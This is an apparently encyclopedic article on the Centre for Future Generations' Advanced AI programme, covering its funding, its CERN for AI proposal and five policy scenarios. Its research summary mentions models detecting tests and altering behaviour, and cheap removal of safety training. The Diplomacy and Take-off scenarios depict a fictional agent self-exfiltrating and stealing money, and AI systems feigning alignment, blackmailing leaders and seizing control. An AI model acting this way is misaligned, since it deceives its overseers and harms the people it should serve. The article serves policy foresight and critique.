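# The Advanced AI programme of the Centre for Future Generations

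## The programme: people, concerns, money and the move to Arq

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) is a non-profit think tank in Brussels that advises policymakers on fast-moving technology. Its Advanced AI programme, which ran there until spring 2026, dealt with the most capable general-purpose AI and what the European Union should do about it. Its staff proposed a "CERN for AI", a publicly funded European research institution named after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. They also wrote five scenarios of how AI might develop and asked the EU for an official report on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds humans at most economically useful cognitive work. The programme's director, Max Reddel, now runs its successor, an independent foundation called Arq.

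CFG says it was founded in 2021 and established its Brussels headquarters in 2023. Its co-founders are Steven Schuurman, who chairs the board, and Laurens de Groot. It was formerly called the International Center for Future Generations (ICFG), the name on its 2024 publications. It had adopted its present name by January 2025, when *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) was published. Besides AI, CFG works on neurotechnology (devices that read or influence the brain), biotechnology and climate interventions, chiefly proposals to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. It chose these fields because each develops quickly, can affect the world unevenly and lacks clear rules for its governance.

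### Staff

Reddel joined in November 2022 as a researcher. CFG's undated notice of his promotion to programme lead, *Announcing*, still uses the name ICFG, which puts the promotion before January 2025. According to CFG's profile, *Max Reddel*, he had previously led work on decisions under deep uncertainty at the Odyssean Institute and, before that, had run communications for the Giordano-Bruno-Foundation Switzerland. While at CFG, he sat on the board of the Talos Network, which prepares people for careers in EU AI governance.

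CFG's *Advanced AI* page lists seven other people. Daan Juijn researched computational governance, the rules for the chips and data centres AI depends on. Bálint Pataki worked on policy as a senior researcher, Eva Behrens as a researcher and Alex Petropoulos as an analyst. David Janků and Bengüsu Özcan were researchers, and Janků focused on designing institutions. Aaron Maniam was the senior fellow.

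### Concerns

CFG uses "advanced AI" to mean highly capable general-purpose AI models and the systems built on them. The most capable models at any given time are called frontier models. The programme's central worry, as stated on its page, is that billions are flowing into the technology but "we still don't know what 'safe AI' is".

The longer version is in CFG's *Strengthening AI trustworthiness*, part of a 2025 series on European security. States that compete over AI have a reason to put speed before safety. Developers do most of the safety testing of their own models, which is a conflict of interest, and the few outside testers have a reason to go easy, since they depend on the developer for access. CFG also points to nuclear power, which stagnated for decades after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, and expects that one conspicuous AI disaster could set off a similar backlash. That last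 argument should appeal even to an official who cares only about growth. Meanwhile Europe trails its rivals in talent, capital and compute, the computing power that developers use to train or run AI. (They count training compute in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single steps of arithmetic.)

Reddel gave a simpler account when he wrote about the Bletchley Declaration, the statement on frontier AI that governments signed at a British summit in 2023. He argued that frontier AI sometimes behaves in ways nobody expected, and that this behaviour is hard to fix if nobody knows what caused it.

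### "We have no science of safe AI"

The programme's fullest treatment of this problem was *We have no science of safe AI*, published under the ICFG name. Janků and Reddel wrote it with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, and Jason Hausenloy, a former visiting fellow. They distinguish engineering, which they define as fixing specific known faults, from science. A science of safe AI would consist of theories and models good enough to anticipate faults, including those of systems not yet built. They say current safety work is nearly all engineering, and they give three reasons.

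The first is that nobody can say how safe is safe enough. Aviation regulators can set a standard for aircraft because an aircraft has one use. A general-purpose model may help to design aircraft and test drugs, so a standard for each use does not fit it. Janků and colleagues would base the standard on what a model can do, whatever its owner uses it for. They compare it to a drone that can carry a heavy payload, which deserves strict scrutiny even if its owner only takes family photos. They then try to apply a car-industry scheme that rates a hazard by its severity, its likelihood and how far a person can still control it. They rate the possible severity for advanced AI as very high, but nobody can complete the assessment, because the models' inner workings are too opaque to estimate likelihood and no standard measure of control exists.

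The second ground is that the main safety techniques are applied after a model has already acquired its abilities. The usual method of alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend, is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, and the developers build a reward function that predicts those ratings and train the model to score well on it. Janków's team object that this rewards what raters like, which is not always what is good, and that it suppresses dangerous abilities without removing them. Anyone who has the model's trained parameters can undo this training for as little as $200. This matters most for open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters so that anyone can run or alter them.

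Testing a model for dangerous abilities before release has a different weakness, which is that it can find dangers but cannot show that none remain. Users got round ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, and new ways of phrasing a request keep drawing out abilities that earlier tests missed. A sufficiently capable model might also detect that it is being tested and change its behaviour. Interpretability researchers, who try to read a model's internal workings, can identify a feature only once it has emerged in a trained model, and what they learn from small models often fails to carry over to large ones. This is the argument's best support for the word "reactive". The evidence comes from models of the GPT-4 generation, but the complaint is that researchers build a model first and examine it afterwards, which remains true of better models.

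The third ground is money, and the argument rests mainly on a comparison with older industries. Janků and colleagues put the safety share of pharmaceutical research and development at about 90%, counting quality assurance and clinical trials. For aerospace, aviation and cars they give up to half, and they cite an estimate that checking critical avionics software costs seven times as much as developing it. For AI they give 2%. In a chart, they divide the 90% by the 2% and claim that drug companies spend 45 times more than AI companies on safety.

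The chart's sources do not support it. The 2% comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* counted about 30,000 safety-related articles between 2017 and 2022 and estimated that they made up 2% of all research articles on AI. The figure is a share of publications, by universities as well as companies, and does not measure spending. A year later, ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* again estimated about 2%, using data through 2023, a deliberately broad definition of safety and a machine classifier that makes some mistakes.

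CFG took the 90% from the top of a 50 to 90% range estimated by mxschons (2024), a physician with experience of clinical trials, in *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies*. The estimate also defines safety broadly. In the worked example of a drug that costs $1 billion to bring to approval, $330 million goes on failed candidates, many of which companies drop because they do not work, and $335 million goes on clinical trials, which test effectiveness as well as safety. mxschons concedes that the costs are hard to separate.

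So the factor of 45 is a share of spending divided by a share of articles. A fairer comparison is available in the same essay, which puts AI companies' spending on safety and quality in the low single digits, with over 95% of the cost going to training. Half of the budget against at most a twentieth is still a factor of ten or more. The gap is probably real, then, though the AI side of it rests on remarks by unnamed insiders. Another ratio in the report has a similar flaw: $250 of commercial money for making AI more powerful against $1 of philanthropic money for making it safer leaves out whatever the companies themselves spend on safety. (The authors are loose with other numbers too. They give GPT-4 about 175 billion parameters, which is the size OpenAI published for GPT-3.)

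Newer evidence is mixed on whether the 2% figure still holds. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* used a language model to classify every paper accepted at three leading machine learning conferences, and put the safety share at 0.3% in 2019 and 8.3% in 2026. Measured by publications, 2% is out of date, at least at the top of the field. ETO's counts also omit unpublished research, so they could miss a good deal of work inside companies. But in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) made a rough count of staff and estimated that everyone focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight.

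Janků and colleagues add that some apparent progress on safety is only progress in capability. They cite a study which found that scores on about half of the usual safety benchmarks rise and fall with general capability. The correlation was 81.2% for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. A model that knows more facts makes fewer of these mistakes, even without any safety work. This point seems stronger than the spending figures because it would hold however large the safety budget was.

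They first call for public funding for safety research, including large dedicated research centres, and for an obligation on private developers to set aside substantial resources of their own. Some of the money should go to new kinds of AI that are safe by design. The aim is for developers to be able to quantify a model's risks and give guarantees before they build a more powerful one. Until then, they want liability for harm, monitoring of who uses large amounts of compute, the ability to shut a system down, and a ban on some systems, such as those that can copy and improve themselves. The idea of a research centre became the programme's main project, CERN for AI.

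mxschons, the physician whose figures they borrowed, drew a different lesson from the drug industry. mxschons objects that developers release models for every purpose at once, and argues that they should narrow the uses and test each one as drug companies do, with enough trials to support a statistical claim. Suppose that *n* independent teams try to get dangerous help out of a model and all of them fail. If the true success rate were *p*, the chance of this would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So 3,000 failures would justify 95% confidence that fewer than one such team in 1,000 would succeed. At $1 million per attempt, the tests would cost $3 billion, which is expensive but not absurd. They would require no deep theory of how models work, which seems to remove a good part of the case for a new science.

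The best reply draws on the CFG authors' second ground. The formula holds only if the trials resemble what happens later, and a model that recognises a test and adjusts its behaviour breaks that assumption, however many trials there are. Narrowing the permitted uses does not help much either once someone steals or leaks the model, because whoever obtains it can ignore the restrictions. mxschons grants that drug trials are not designed to catch people who want to use the product as a weapon. These points are convincing against treating trials as a guarantee, but much less so against using them to improve on current practice. Janků and colleagues also ask for confident estimates of risk, so the two positions are closer than the report's title suggests.

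### Money

CFG relies on philanthropy. According to its *Funding principles* page, its seed money comes from the Dreamery Foundation, through which Schuurman gives, and the Tanka Foundation. This money covers the basic costs of the first five years. The Powoki Foundation contributes to general operating costs. CFG refuses money from political parties and takes no "primary funding" from governments or corporations, a wording that leaves room for smaller public grants. CFG discloses on the same page that the Dreamery Foundation has backed pro-climate and pro-European parties in the Netherlands, in Germany and at European level. In its *Policy Plan 2026-2028* (2025), CFG set a goal of having no single donor provide most of its income, and added that this might take time.

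CFG spent €7.28 million in 2025 and took in €5.58 million, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), and it covered the difference from reserves. It reports its spending by type of cost, not by programme, so the Advanced AI team's share is not public. The *Standard form publication requirement*, which CFG files as a charity, shows that the Dutch foundation at the centre of CFG ran a deficit of €1.07 million in 2024 and €1.71 million in 2025. By the end of 2025 the foundation's continuity reserve had fallen to €464,976, less than a month's spending.

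Two grants went specifically to the AI work. One came from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds speculative research. ARIA's £59 million *Safeguarded AI* programme aims to develop AI systems with mathematical proofs of safe behaviour, which is close to the "safe by design" research that Janků and colleagues called for. Most of the programme is technical, but ARIA also chose six teams to study how such systems would fit into society and law. Petropoulos led one of them, with a project on "AI-enabled Governance Models for Advanced AI R&D Organisations". ARIA's listing gives no grant amount and no resulting publication, so there is little basis for judging what the grant achieved.

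The other grant is a small one from ACX Grants, a programme run by the blogger Scott Alexander, which gave $30,000 in 2025 for a quantitative model and a public dashboard linking the five scenarios to indicators such as world GDP and unemployment. On 30 July 2026, CFG's chief executive, Thomas Lingard, posted the final grant report on the funding site Manifund. The grant came to €25,613 after fees, and CFG spent €25,034.62 on a foresight analyst's salary from January to April 2026. Lingard names *AI preparedness*, CFG's report on policy options for Europe, as the main output. It came out at the start of April and has an interactive tool for exploring the options. Lingard also mentions work on the dashboard but links to no finished one, so CFG seems to have delivered something somewhat different from what the grant was for.

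### The move to Arq

CFG announced the split in an undated notice, *CFG's Advanced AI programme finds a new home*, which was online by 11 May 2026. The board said that preparing for AGI had gone from a niche concern to a mainstream priority in the European institutions, and that such a fast-moving field needed its own organisation. It therefore transferred the existing Advanced AI work to Arq, which Reddel leads and which is financially and operationally independent of CFG.

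The decision looks fairly sudden. As late as 4 November 2025, the board had approved a plan that put the CERN for AI at the centre of CFG's own AI work for 2026. The board gave no financial reason for the decision and the accounts do not prove one, though the state of the reserves makes costs a possible reason.

At least two of the staff went with Reddel. A June 2026 event page, Brussels AGI Collective's *Europe 2031*, lists Petropoulos as Arq's chief of staff and Juijn as its director of research. The event presented a scenario of the same name about a Europe that reacts too slowly to AI. Juijn and Petropoulos write in *Europe 2031* that people did most of the work on the scenario in their free time and that Arq paid for things like the website.

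AI is still one of CFG's four fields, but CFG now asks how much an AI system should decide for itself, in which settings, and who should oversee it. It also kept its project on the energy demand of data centres and the Enforcement Tracker, which collects evidence on how authorities apply the EU's digital laws, including the AI Act and the data protection rules. The five scenarios remain on CFG's website as a flagship publication, and in July 2026 Lingard wrote that CFG was still presenting the scenario project's findings to policymakers.

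## The proposal for a CERN for AI

In July 2024 Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, said she would propose a European AI Research Council in which Europe could "pool all of our resources, similar to the approach taken with CERN". Two months later, The Next Web's *CERN for AI may be the EU's 'last chance'* (2024) still described the idea as a proposal with few details. The programme set out to supply those details. In *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, Reddel and Pataki criticised earlier proposals for focusing narrowly on the use of AI in science and academia. They wanted an institution that would build world-leading models, and they thought it could win the EU a market share worth trillions of euros.

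### The argument from scale

*CERN for AI*, the programme's first full report on the idea, by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, was published on 4 September 2024. It argues that Europe spreads its money too thinly to train a frontier model. Sixteen member states, for example, were sharing less than €100 million to train models in their own languages. The eight supercomputers of EuroHPC, the EU's joint supercomputing body, held some 32,000 AI chips between them, most of an older generation. Microsoft reportedly aimed to have 1.8 million by the end of 2024, 56 times as many. The report puts the gap in computing power at roughly a hundredfold, because more of Microsoft's chips were new.

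The comparison is lopsided because it sets one company's worldwide stock against public machines only, leaving out private data centres in Europe. The report also says that a single EuroHPC site could buy at most about 5,000 of Nvidia's next generation of "superchips", which is more telling because a developer needs its chips close together to train a large model.

These numbers are now out of date. In April 2026 the Centre for Future Generations estimated that Europe had about 5% of the world's AI compute. The EU plans to build "AI gigafactories", very large data centres that it will fund together with governments and companies. They would hold about 500,000 advanced chips in total, while OpenAI expected to own more than a million by the end of 2025.

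Juijn and colleagues list nine features that the institution would need: several research bets on trustworthy AI, competitive compute, strong leadership, governance that is both quick and democratic, tiered security, private partners, dedicated hubs for talent and compute, room for members outside the EU, and a way to share the benefits. (In the body of the report, a policy on open-source models takes the place of governance, which they left for a sequel.)

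The research bets are the most original part of the proposal. Three to ten programmes would pursue approaches that the American companies neglect, such as systems that combine neural networks with explicit logic, or systems whose behaviour provably stays within set limits. Juijn and colleagues do not want Europe to copy these companies, which have better infrastructure and years of confidential know-how. The companies also have similar strategies, so if their shared approach cannot produce safe AI, they will all fail. This argument follows from the Advanced AI programme's earlier claim that there is no science of safe AI.

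Juijn and colleagues argue that neglected ideas need as many chips as the market leaders have because almost any method improves with more compute, good researchers go where the compute is, and trying several approaches at once takes more compute than trying one. The points about researchers and parallel approaches are sensible. The point about methods justifies a huge cluster only for an idea that has already worked on a small one, which seems a reason to buy the chips in stages.

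### What €31.5 billion would buy

The report gives the price as €30–35 billion over three years. The calculation behind it comes to €31.5 billion.

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 200,000 Nvidia GB200 superchips at €65,000 each | €13 billion |
| Interconnect | 28% on top of the chip price within racks, 15% between racks | €5 billion |
| Buildings, cooling and power equipment | €14 million per megawatt, for 470 megawatts | €6.5 billion |
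| Staff | 3,000 people at €500,000 a year | €4.5 billion |
| Energy | 80% utilisation, 25% overhead, €0.07 per kilowatt-hour | €1.5 billion |
| Other operations | Lump sum | €1 billion |

Two cost entries do not follow from their assumptions, though the errors cancel out and leave the total unchanged. Interconnect, at 28% plus 15% of the €13 billion chip cost, should come to €5.6 billion. The energy assumptions imply a constant draw of 470 megawatts, which would cost about €0.9 billion over three years.

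Nearly four-fifths of the money would go on building and equipping the data centres. Each superchip contains two AI chips, so the institution would own 400,000 AI chips, on at most five campuses. Juijn and colleagues calculated that 40,000 superchips on one campus could train models as large as those the leading companies were then developing. The aim was to match those companies' infrastructure by 2026. But OpenAI expected to have a million chips by the end of 2025, so the EU would have fallen well behind even if it had placed the whole order in 2024.

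### The 2025 blueprint

The sequel, *Building CERN for AI* by Petropoulos and colleagues, describes how the institution would be organised. It would be a Joint Undertaking, a kind of EU body for research partnerships between public and private members, set up under Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. CFG had asked an outside organisation, The Good Lobby, to compare the legal models of six institutions, including the original CERN, and the Joint Undertaking ranked highest. A Joint Undertaking can take private money, sell products and set its own pay. It is also quick to create. EuroHPC, a Joint Undertaking, was operating ten months after the Commission proposed it. But EuroHPC is also a warning, because it adopted restrictive hiring rules, missed its recruitment target and had only 36 staff in 2023.

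The founding members would be EU and European Economic Area countries, the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada. Each would nominate one political representative to a Member Representative Board, which would appoint the Executive Director. The Executive Director would choose the directors of research, infrastructure, security and operations.

The governance has two tiers. The countries' representatives decide strategy, and the Executive Director's team runs everything else. Each country's vote depends partly on what it has paid, and major decisions need a weighted supermajority. Two boards of independent experts inform the representatives. The Mission Alignment Board audits whether the institution is keeping to its purpose, and the Scaling and Deployment Board advises on how far to scale up a programme and how to release its models.

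Suppose a researcher wants to build a model that finds and repairs flaws in software. She answers an open call and becomes a Programme Director on probation. The Director of Research appoints a panel of independent experts, who help her refine the plan for three months and then recommend whether to go ahead. If the leadership approves the programme, it assigns it to a security tier. Because the model could also help attackers, the programme goes into the upper tier, where an in-house team works with little outside contact. A less sensitive project would normally go into the lower tier, where its director would mainly fund and coordinate teams at universities and companies. That arrangement copies ARPA, the American defence research agency now called DARPA, which gives its programme directors money and wide freedom for a fixed period.

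Five years later, the model works and the team wants to release it. The institution could publish the model's parameters, license them to vetted companies, or keep them on its own servers and sell access. Publishing them would help small software firms across Europe, but it would also help criminals, so the Scaling and Deployment Board might propose licences. Because the decision is significant, it then goes to the Member Representative Board, where the countries that paid the most have the most say and the experts' advice is not binding.

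Petropoulos and colleagues favour this arrangement because they think governments should answer to the public for such choices. They also say the board would have no formal outside oversight. This looks like the weakest point of the design, because a government that wanted to keep newly found flaws for its own intelligence service could argue for secrecy, and little except other countries' votes would stop it.

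Countries that join later could become full members, with votes and access to the upper tier, or partial members, who would pay less and take part only in low-security work. The blueprint also provides for suspending or expelling a member, for instance over unauthorised technology transfer.

For security, the 2024 report uses a five-level scale from RAND, an American think tank. The lower tier would meet levels 1 and 2. The upper tier would meet levels 3 and 4, which should stop criminal gangs, disloyal staff and most standard operations by the leading cyber powers. A top-priority operation by such a power could still succeed, because only level 5 is meant to withstand one. This is awkward because Juijn and colleagues criticise Google DeepMind for admitting that its own security would not keep out state actors. They accept that the upper tier may need level 5 later.

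Most of the initial funding would come from the EU, national governments and private partners such as data centre operators. Licence fees, company sponsorship of particular programmes and renting out spare compute would add to it. The first €30–35 billion would last only three years, and AI chips last about four, so Petropoulos and colleagues ask for long-term commitments like those at the original CERN. Members there sign up for at least seven years.

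The 2024 report suggests distributing the benefits through a system of shares, on terms that help smaller countries but still encourage larger ones to invest more. A Joint Undertaking normally keeps any surplus, though its governing board can vote to pay it out. Neither report gives a formula for dividing the money.

### RAISE and the programme's response

The Commission named its own plan RAISE, short for Resource for AI Science in Europe. When the Commission asked for evidence in 2025, CFG tried to turn RAISE into the research arm of its proposed CERN for AI. CFG's *Response to the call for evidence on a European strategy for AI* recommended a central hub with in-house teams, alongside ARPA-style programmes spread across Europe. CFG wanted RAISE to be legally independent of the Commission, so that it could pay competitive wages, and to become the main user of the public share of gigafactory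 compute. It added that RAISE could rent cloud capacity to start work before the gigafactories opened.

The European Commission's *A European Strategy for Artificial Intelligence in Science* (2025) came out on 8 October and took little of this advice. CFG replied the next day with a press release, *The RAISE trilemma*. It praised the Commission's diagnosis but thought the strategy was "trying to do too many things at once", and it named three options:

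- RAISE could give academics access to compute. It was reasonably well suited to this, but with so few European AI companies to use the results, much of the benefit might go abroad.
- RAISE could become an ARPA-style funding agency, like Germany's SPRIN-D. That would take quick decisions and an appetite for risk, and CFG saw a passive virtual network whose secretariat coordinates grants.
- RAISE could become a true frontier lab with its own researchers. This was the full CERN for AI, and CFG admitted that the money it needed might be out of reach under the EU's current constraints.

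The demand to choose only one approach seems inconsistent with CFG's own blueprint, which combines an ARPA-style agency with an in-house lab. The best defence is that the blueprint assumed about €30 billion in funding, and a body with a small fraction of that cannot afford both.

The press release also pointed out that member states and companies would allocate at least 83% of the gigafactories' compute. If the total is 500,000 chips, that leaves the EU with at most 85,000, which RAISE would have to share with other users.

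On 3 November 2025 the European Commission launched a pilot of RAISE. The Commission's *Commission launches ‘Resource for AI Science in Europe’* (2025) calls RAISE a "virtual institute". According to CEPIS's *EU Launches €107 Million RAISE Pilot to Boost AI-Driven Scientific Research*, the pilot receives €107 million from Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, and a further €600 million pays for access to gigafactories. The total is just over 2% of what CFG had asked for.

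The RAISE pilot has since grown mostly by adding networks. The SCIANCE project, which began in January 2026, is testing the structure of a secretariat and setting research priorities in five fields, from physics to the humanities, according to OpenAIRE's *SCIANCE project kicks off* (2026). An EU call, CORDIS's *Apply AI*, invited leading institutes to form a consortium for research on AI itself. At the end of August 2026, RAISE was still in its pilot phase and still recruiting an academic advisory board, as era.gv.at's *Call for experts for RAISE High-Level Academic Advisory Board is closing soon* (2026) reports.

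EGI's *RAISE Hub* (2026) describes the online gateway to people, data and computing power that RAISE opened in October 2026. At a summit in Dublin the same week, the Commission invited companies and foundations to contribute models, compute, data and training. The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026) names Nvidia, Mistral and Google DeepMind among the first to pledge. According to trend's *Google stellt seine KI europäischen Forschern zur Verfügung* (2026), Google will open its most advanced scientific tools, such as the protein model AlphaFold 3, to 200 RAISE-supported researchers chosen by the Commission.

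RAISE has ended up closest to the option of giving academics access to computing. That may well be useful to them, but CFG wanted a CERN for AI to make Europe less dependent on American companies, and one of those companies is supplying RAISE's tools.

### Cost, concentration and the treaty alternative

The obvious objection to the full proposal is its cost. Juijn and colleagues concede that moving so much money within the EU budget is unrealistic and that new EU revenue would almost certainly not come in time. That leaves joint borrowing, as during the pandemic, or a pool of public and private money. They argue that a large investment is still the cautious choice, because a cheap, second-rate model would earn almost nothing in a market where the winner takes most, and the EU could rent out the chips if the project failed.

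The chart accompanying this argument shows returns turning positive only above a large investment, but its caption describes the numbers as illustrative, so the chart is not evidence for the claim. Renting out the chips would recover some of the money, but less each year, because the chips last about four years.

CFG has also cited the Chinese company DeepSeek to make two different points. The blueprint presents it as proof that a newcomer with modest resources can compete, whereas the submission on RAISE stresses that DeepSeek needed infrastructure worth billions. Both can be true, but if a few billion brought DeepSeek close to the leaders, CFG should have explained why Europe needed over thirty billion.

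A second dispute is whether to build one centre or a network. A network would be open to more researchers, might include more varied opinions and would let more governments show voters a return on their money. Juijn and colleagues reply that chips have to exchange data at high speed during training, and that there are too few top researchers to spread across several sites. The technical argument is sound, but it applies only to the chips. Researchers can use a distant data centre, as Juijn and colleagues acknowledge by separating the talent hub from the compute hubs. The case for a single talent hub therefore depends on the benefits of working side by side, for which they cite Silicon Valley as their main evidence. The blueprint's ARPA-style programmes are a reasonable compromise, since they spread some of the work but keep the sensitive teams together.

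Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens agree with CFG that Europe needs a single centre but disagree about its legal form. They chair and co-lead CAIRNE, a confederation of European AI laboratories, which published its own report in December 2025. According to CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026), they argue that current EU initiatives fall short of a real CERN and that Europe needs a publicly governed, treaty-based centre with CERN's independence and stability.

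Petropoulos and colleagues had rejected a treaty because governments would take years to agree on one. But a treaty would place the centre outside the EU's budget cycle and let Britain or Switzerland join directly, whereas non-EU countries take part in EuroHPC through their association with EU research programmes. Which model is better depends on the centre's purpose, because an institution that has to catch up with OpenAI cannot wait several years for its legal basis, while one that does basic research over decades probably can.

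### The 2026 revision

In April 2026 CFG changed the purpose of its proposed CERN for AI. *AI preparedness* still includes the project among its policy options, but CFG now says that Europe is unlikely to develop systems that compete with those of the best-resourced American and Chinese labs, because European institutions cannot mobilise the necessary capital, compute and talent in time. CFG adds that some assumptions in its earlier work "have since evolved".

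Under the revised proposal, the institution would develop methods for trustworthy AI that other developers could adopt, explore neglected approaches and apply AI to problems such as pandemics and the climate. It might get its compute from the gigafactories, and Japan and South Korea would also be founding partners. CFG classes it as a long-term measure and gives no new cost estimate. The revision is incomplete, since in the summary of the same report the institution would still "train sovereign models".

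The argument about research diversity holds up best of those made in 2024. If the leading companies all follow similar strategies, a public institute that tries something else is valuable whether or not it catches up with them. However, the companies would need to adopt its findings, and CFG says little about why they would. The argument for independent expertise has arguably grown stronger, because a continent that buys its AI from abroad has a greater need for people who can check the sellers' claims.

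The economic argument mostly fails without competitive models. There would be no trillion-euro market share, and the licence fees meant to fund members' dividends would shrink. This also weakens the plan for joint borrowing, because Juijn and colleagues had said that the institution must pay for itself if the EU was to borrow for it. The argument for strategic autonomy partly holds, because a weaker European model would still provide some insurance if foreign companies cut off access to theirs, though it would be a poor substitute.

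The argument from scale is the hardest to judge. CFG still calls scale "non-negotiable", and tests on frontier systems do need a lot of compute. But CFG based its figure of 200,000 superchips on what competitors were buying. Now that competition is no longer the aim, that figure has lost its basis, as has much of the urgency that counted against a treaty.

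## Five AI scenarios and twenty policy options

*Advanced AI: Possible Futures*, the programme's scenario study, starts from the premise that nobody knows which future is coming, whereas the first version of the CERN for AI was a plan for a future in which Europe could still catch up. CFG published the study on 10 July 2025. Özcan and Juijn wrote it with Jakob Graabak and Sam Bogerd from CFG's foresight team. It tells five stories that begin in 2025, each with two endings, so that officials can ask whether a policy would make sense in all of them.

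### How CFG built the scenarios

The team started with 25 parameters that could change important decisions about AI, although CFG's methodology page lists only 22. They kept the nine that seemed most independent of one another and turned each into a yes-or-no question:

- Can AI agents reliably do routine office tasks of more than five steps?
- Can AI make AI research and development at least three times faster?
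- Do safeguards prevent misuse on a huge scale, such as an attack that kills over a million people?
- Does anyone know a method of alignment that still works when humans can no longer judge a model's output?
- Is the leading American developer less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one?
- Is one developer at least a year ahead of all the others?
- Can anyone download a model trained with more than 10²⁷ FLOP?
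- Have the American and Chinese governments both launched big projects, for instance of over $10 billion, to beat each other in AI?
- Have at least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, agreed on binding limits to AI development?

Nine such questions have 2⁹ = 512 possible sets of answers. The team went through pairs and triplets of answers and threw out those they found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. They then grouped what was left into about ten storylines, which became the ten endings after several rounds of revision.

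Experts from universities, civil society and government commented on the drafts, mostly between September and November 2024. CFG excluded people who worked in the AI industry. It counts 20 experts but names 18, three of whom were its own senior fellows. The first draft of Arms Race always ended in open conflict, and the experts' feedback led CFG to add a second ending, a long standoff.

CFG stopped updating the stories in April 2025. DeepSeek had released its R1 model in January, after the structured feedback sessions, so CFG added it to the stories without a second formal round of feedback.

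The team considered giving each scenario a probability but decided against it, because they wanted officials to think through every possibility instead of arguing about which was most likely. That is reasonable for a workshop, but less helpful to a finance ministry that has to choose between two expensive measures. It also fits poorly with the headline of CFG's press release, *Business as usual AI future is impossible warns new scenario analysis*, since calling something impossible is a claim about its probability. CFG also rules out business as usual in the study, arguing that existing AI is enough to transform society. But in the same paragraph it calls futures without disruption only unlikely, and one of the study's endings comes fairly close to business as usual.

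### The five stories

The full scenarios are in CFG's *The future of AI*. They differ mainly in how fast AI improves and how many developers stay at the frontier. The companies in them are fictional.

In **Plateau**, developers run out of good training data and more compute brings little improvement. AI agents lose track of long tasks, and investors stop paying for ever larger data centres. In one ending, A Bright Winter, AI shares crash but cheap, modest AI spreads, and by 2029 people see it as "just another tool in society's toolkit". In another ending, Decentralised Mayhem, one last big training run succeeds. A rival then publishes a similar model, outsiders strip out its safeguards, and a wave of automated hacking follows.

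**Big AI** assumes American control over the chip supply, growing restrictions on open-weight models, and capable agents that still need supervision. Five American companies come to dominate. In The Agent Economy, a European company trains a competitive model in a new European data centre, which gives customers an alternative. In Silicon Blackmail, customers have no such alternative, and the American companies start suspending their European services when Brussels refuses to weaken its rules.

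In **Diplomacy**, an agent called Nova copies itself to outside servers in 2027 and steals about $140,000 before its developer notices. The damage is small, but the incident shocks the public and leads governments to agree to fund safety research together. In 2029 the US and China stop their companies from releasing more capable models, but both countries keep developing them internally. In one ending, Licensed Utopia, researchers solve alignment, and a treaty lets a few licensed companies build very advanced systems and taxes them at 25%. In the other, Unstable Pause, researchers do not solve it, and in 2031 both countries start using more capable systems again in secret facilities.

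In **Arms Race**, the US and China treat AI as a military asset, and neither can verify what the other is doing. The US starts a secret project with its three leading companies, and China steals one company's models. In 2028 China proposes a pause, which the US refuses. In the Hot War continuation, China invades Taiwan, automated systems do much of the fighting, and the US threatens to use nuclear weapons. In Multipolar World, there is instead a blockade and a nuclear standoff, followed by an uneasy truce in which the EU helps to inspect data centres and becomes a third power.

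**Take-off** is the most extreme scenario. It assumes that AI systems take over their own development, training compute grows more than fivefold a year, and governments back their national champions and put off safety work. In February 2026, a new generation of agents can design complex software. By mid-year they have doubled the pace of work on algorithms, but a shortage of chips for experiments limits overall progress to 1.5 times its earlier speed. In 2027 the leading American company, FrontierAI, keeps its best model for internal use and skips the safeguards that a public release would need. A few of its researchers notice that the models no longer seem to break any rules and suspect they have learned to look aligned, but executives ignore their concerns.

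By summer 2028 FrontierAI and its Chinese rival, UnboundAI, have automated nearly all of their research. FrontierAI then releases a system that could replace almost any remote worker, and UnboundAI responds with superintelligent models, two of which anyone can download. Terrorists use one of these to design a virus. Intelligence agencies notice in time to prevent an epidemic, though a few people die. By 2030 AI systems run whole organisations, and human managers mostly approve what they recommend.

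In the happier ending, The Cognitive Revolution, the systems remain broadly friendly, economic growth reaches double digits, and most countries introduce a basic income. In Loss of Control, the suspicious researchers were right. The systems have only pretended to be friendly, and each has its own goals. In 2032 they kill or blackmail political and business leaders. The systems agree to build a joint successor, which keeps the remaining humans in comfortable enclaves while it expands into space.

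### Problems with the method

One of CFG's rules for discarding combinations excludes any arms race without automated AI research, on the grounds that governments would not otherwise see AI as urgent enough. This removes 128 of the 512 combinations. The rule looks wrong, because governments can race out of fear of what a rival will soon have. CFG's own Arms Race story starts this way. The American project begins in 2026, after a model finds unknown flaws in widely used software, and AI speeds up research dramatically only about a year later. CFG could reply that its questions describe a whole period and ignore the order of events, but the rule would still exclude a race that both sides start out of mistaken fear.

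Under another rule, a narrow American lead cannot, without a treaty, coexist with a clear front-runner, meaning a developer at least a year ahead of everyone else. CFG first defines a narrow lead as less than a year ahead of China but, when it applies the rule, as at least a year ahead. A narrow lead and a clear front-runner can easily coexist under the second definition. Under the first, the rule holds only if the front-runner is American, so CFG leaves out, without saying so, the case of a Chinese company with a long lead. None of the ten endings covers that case, which is a serious gap in a study meant to prepare Europe for surprises.

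A third rule is stated backwards. CFG says it left out worlds in which powerful open-weight models exist without large-scale misuse, but the combination it gives, open models with inadequate safeguards, is the one in which misuse happens.

These mistakes probably did limited damage, because the team relied on judgement and rewrote the stories several times. But the figure of 512 combinations makes the search look more thorough than it was.

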